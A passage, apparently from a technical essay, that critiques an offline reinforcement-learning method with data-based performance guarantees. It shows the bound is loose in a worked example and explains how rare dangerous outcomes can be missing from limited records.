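where V_max is the highest possible return and M is the number of state-action pairs with at least n records. Rare pairs don't enter the formula, so adding more of them doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the numbers are discouraging. With γ = 0.99, V_max = 100, M = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and n = 50, the return could fall by up to 4,800, which rules out nothing. For measurements that vary continuously, the method groups nearby states, and the guarantee also assumes that their values differ only slightly.

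The method doesn't save memory either, because the version for continuous measurements stores the whole recording, and the doctors have to remain available. An engineer could apply its rule to a simplified policy by using that policy where data are dense and the original elsewhere.

A lot of data about a state can still contain little evidence of a rare danger that follows from it. If an action leads to disaster once in 1,000 uses, 50 recorded uses will contain no disaster about 95% of the time. The action may then look better than the alternatives, and the method would recommend it in a state that comes up every day.
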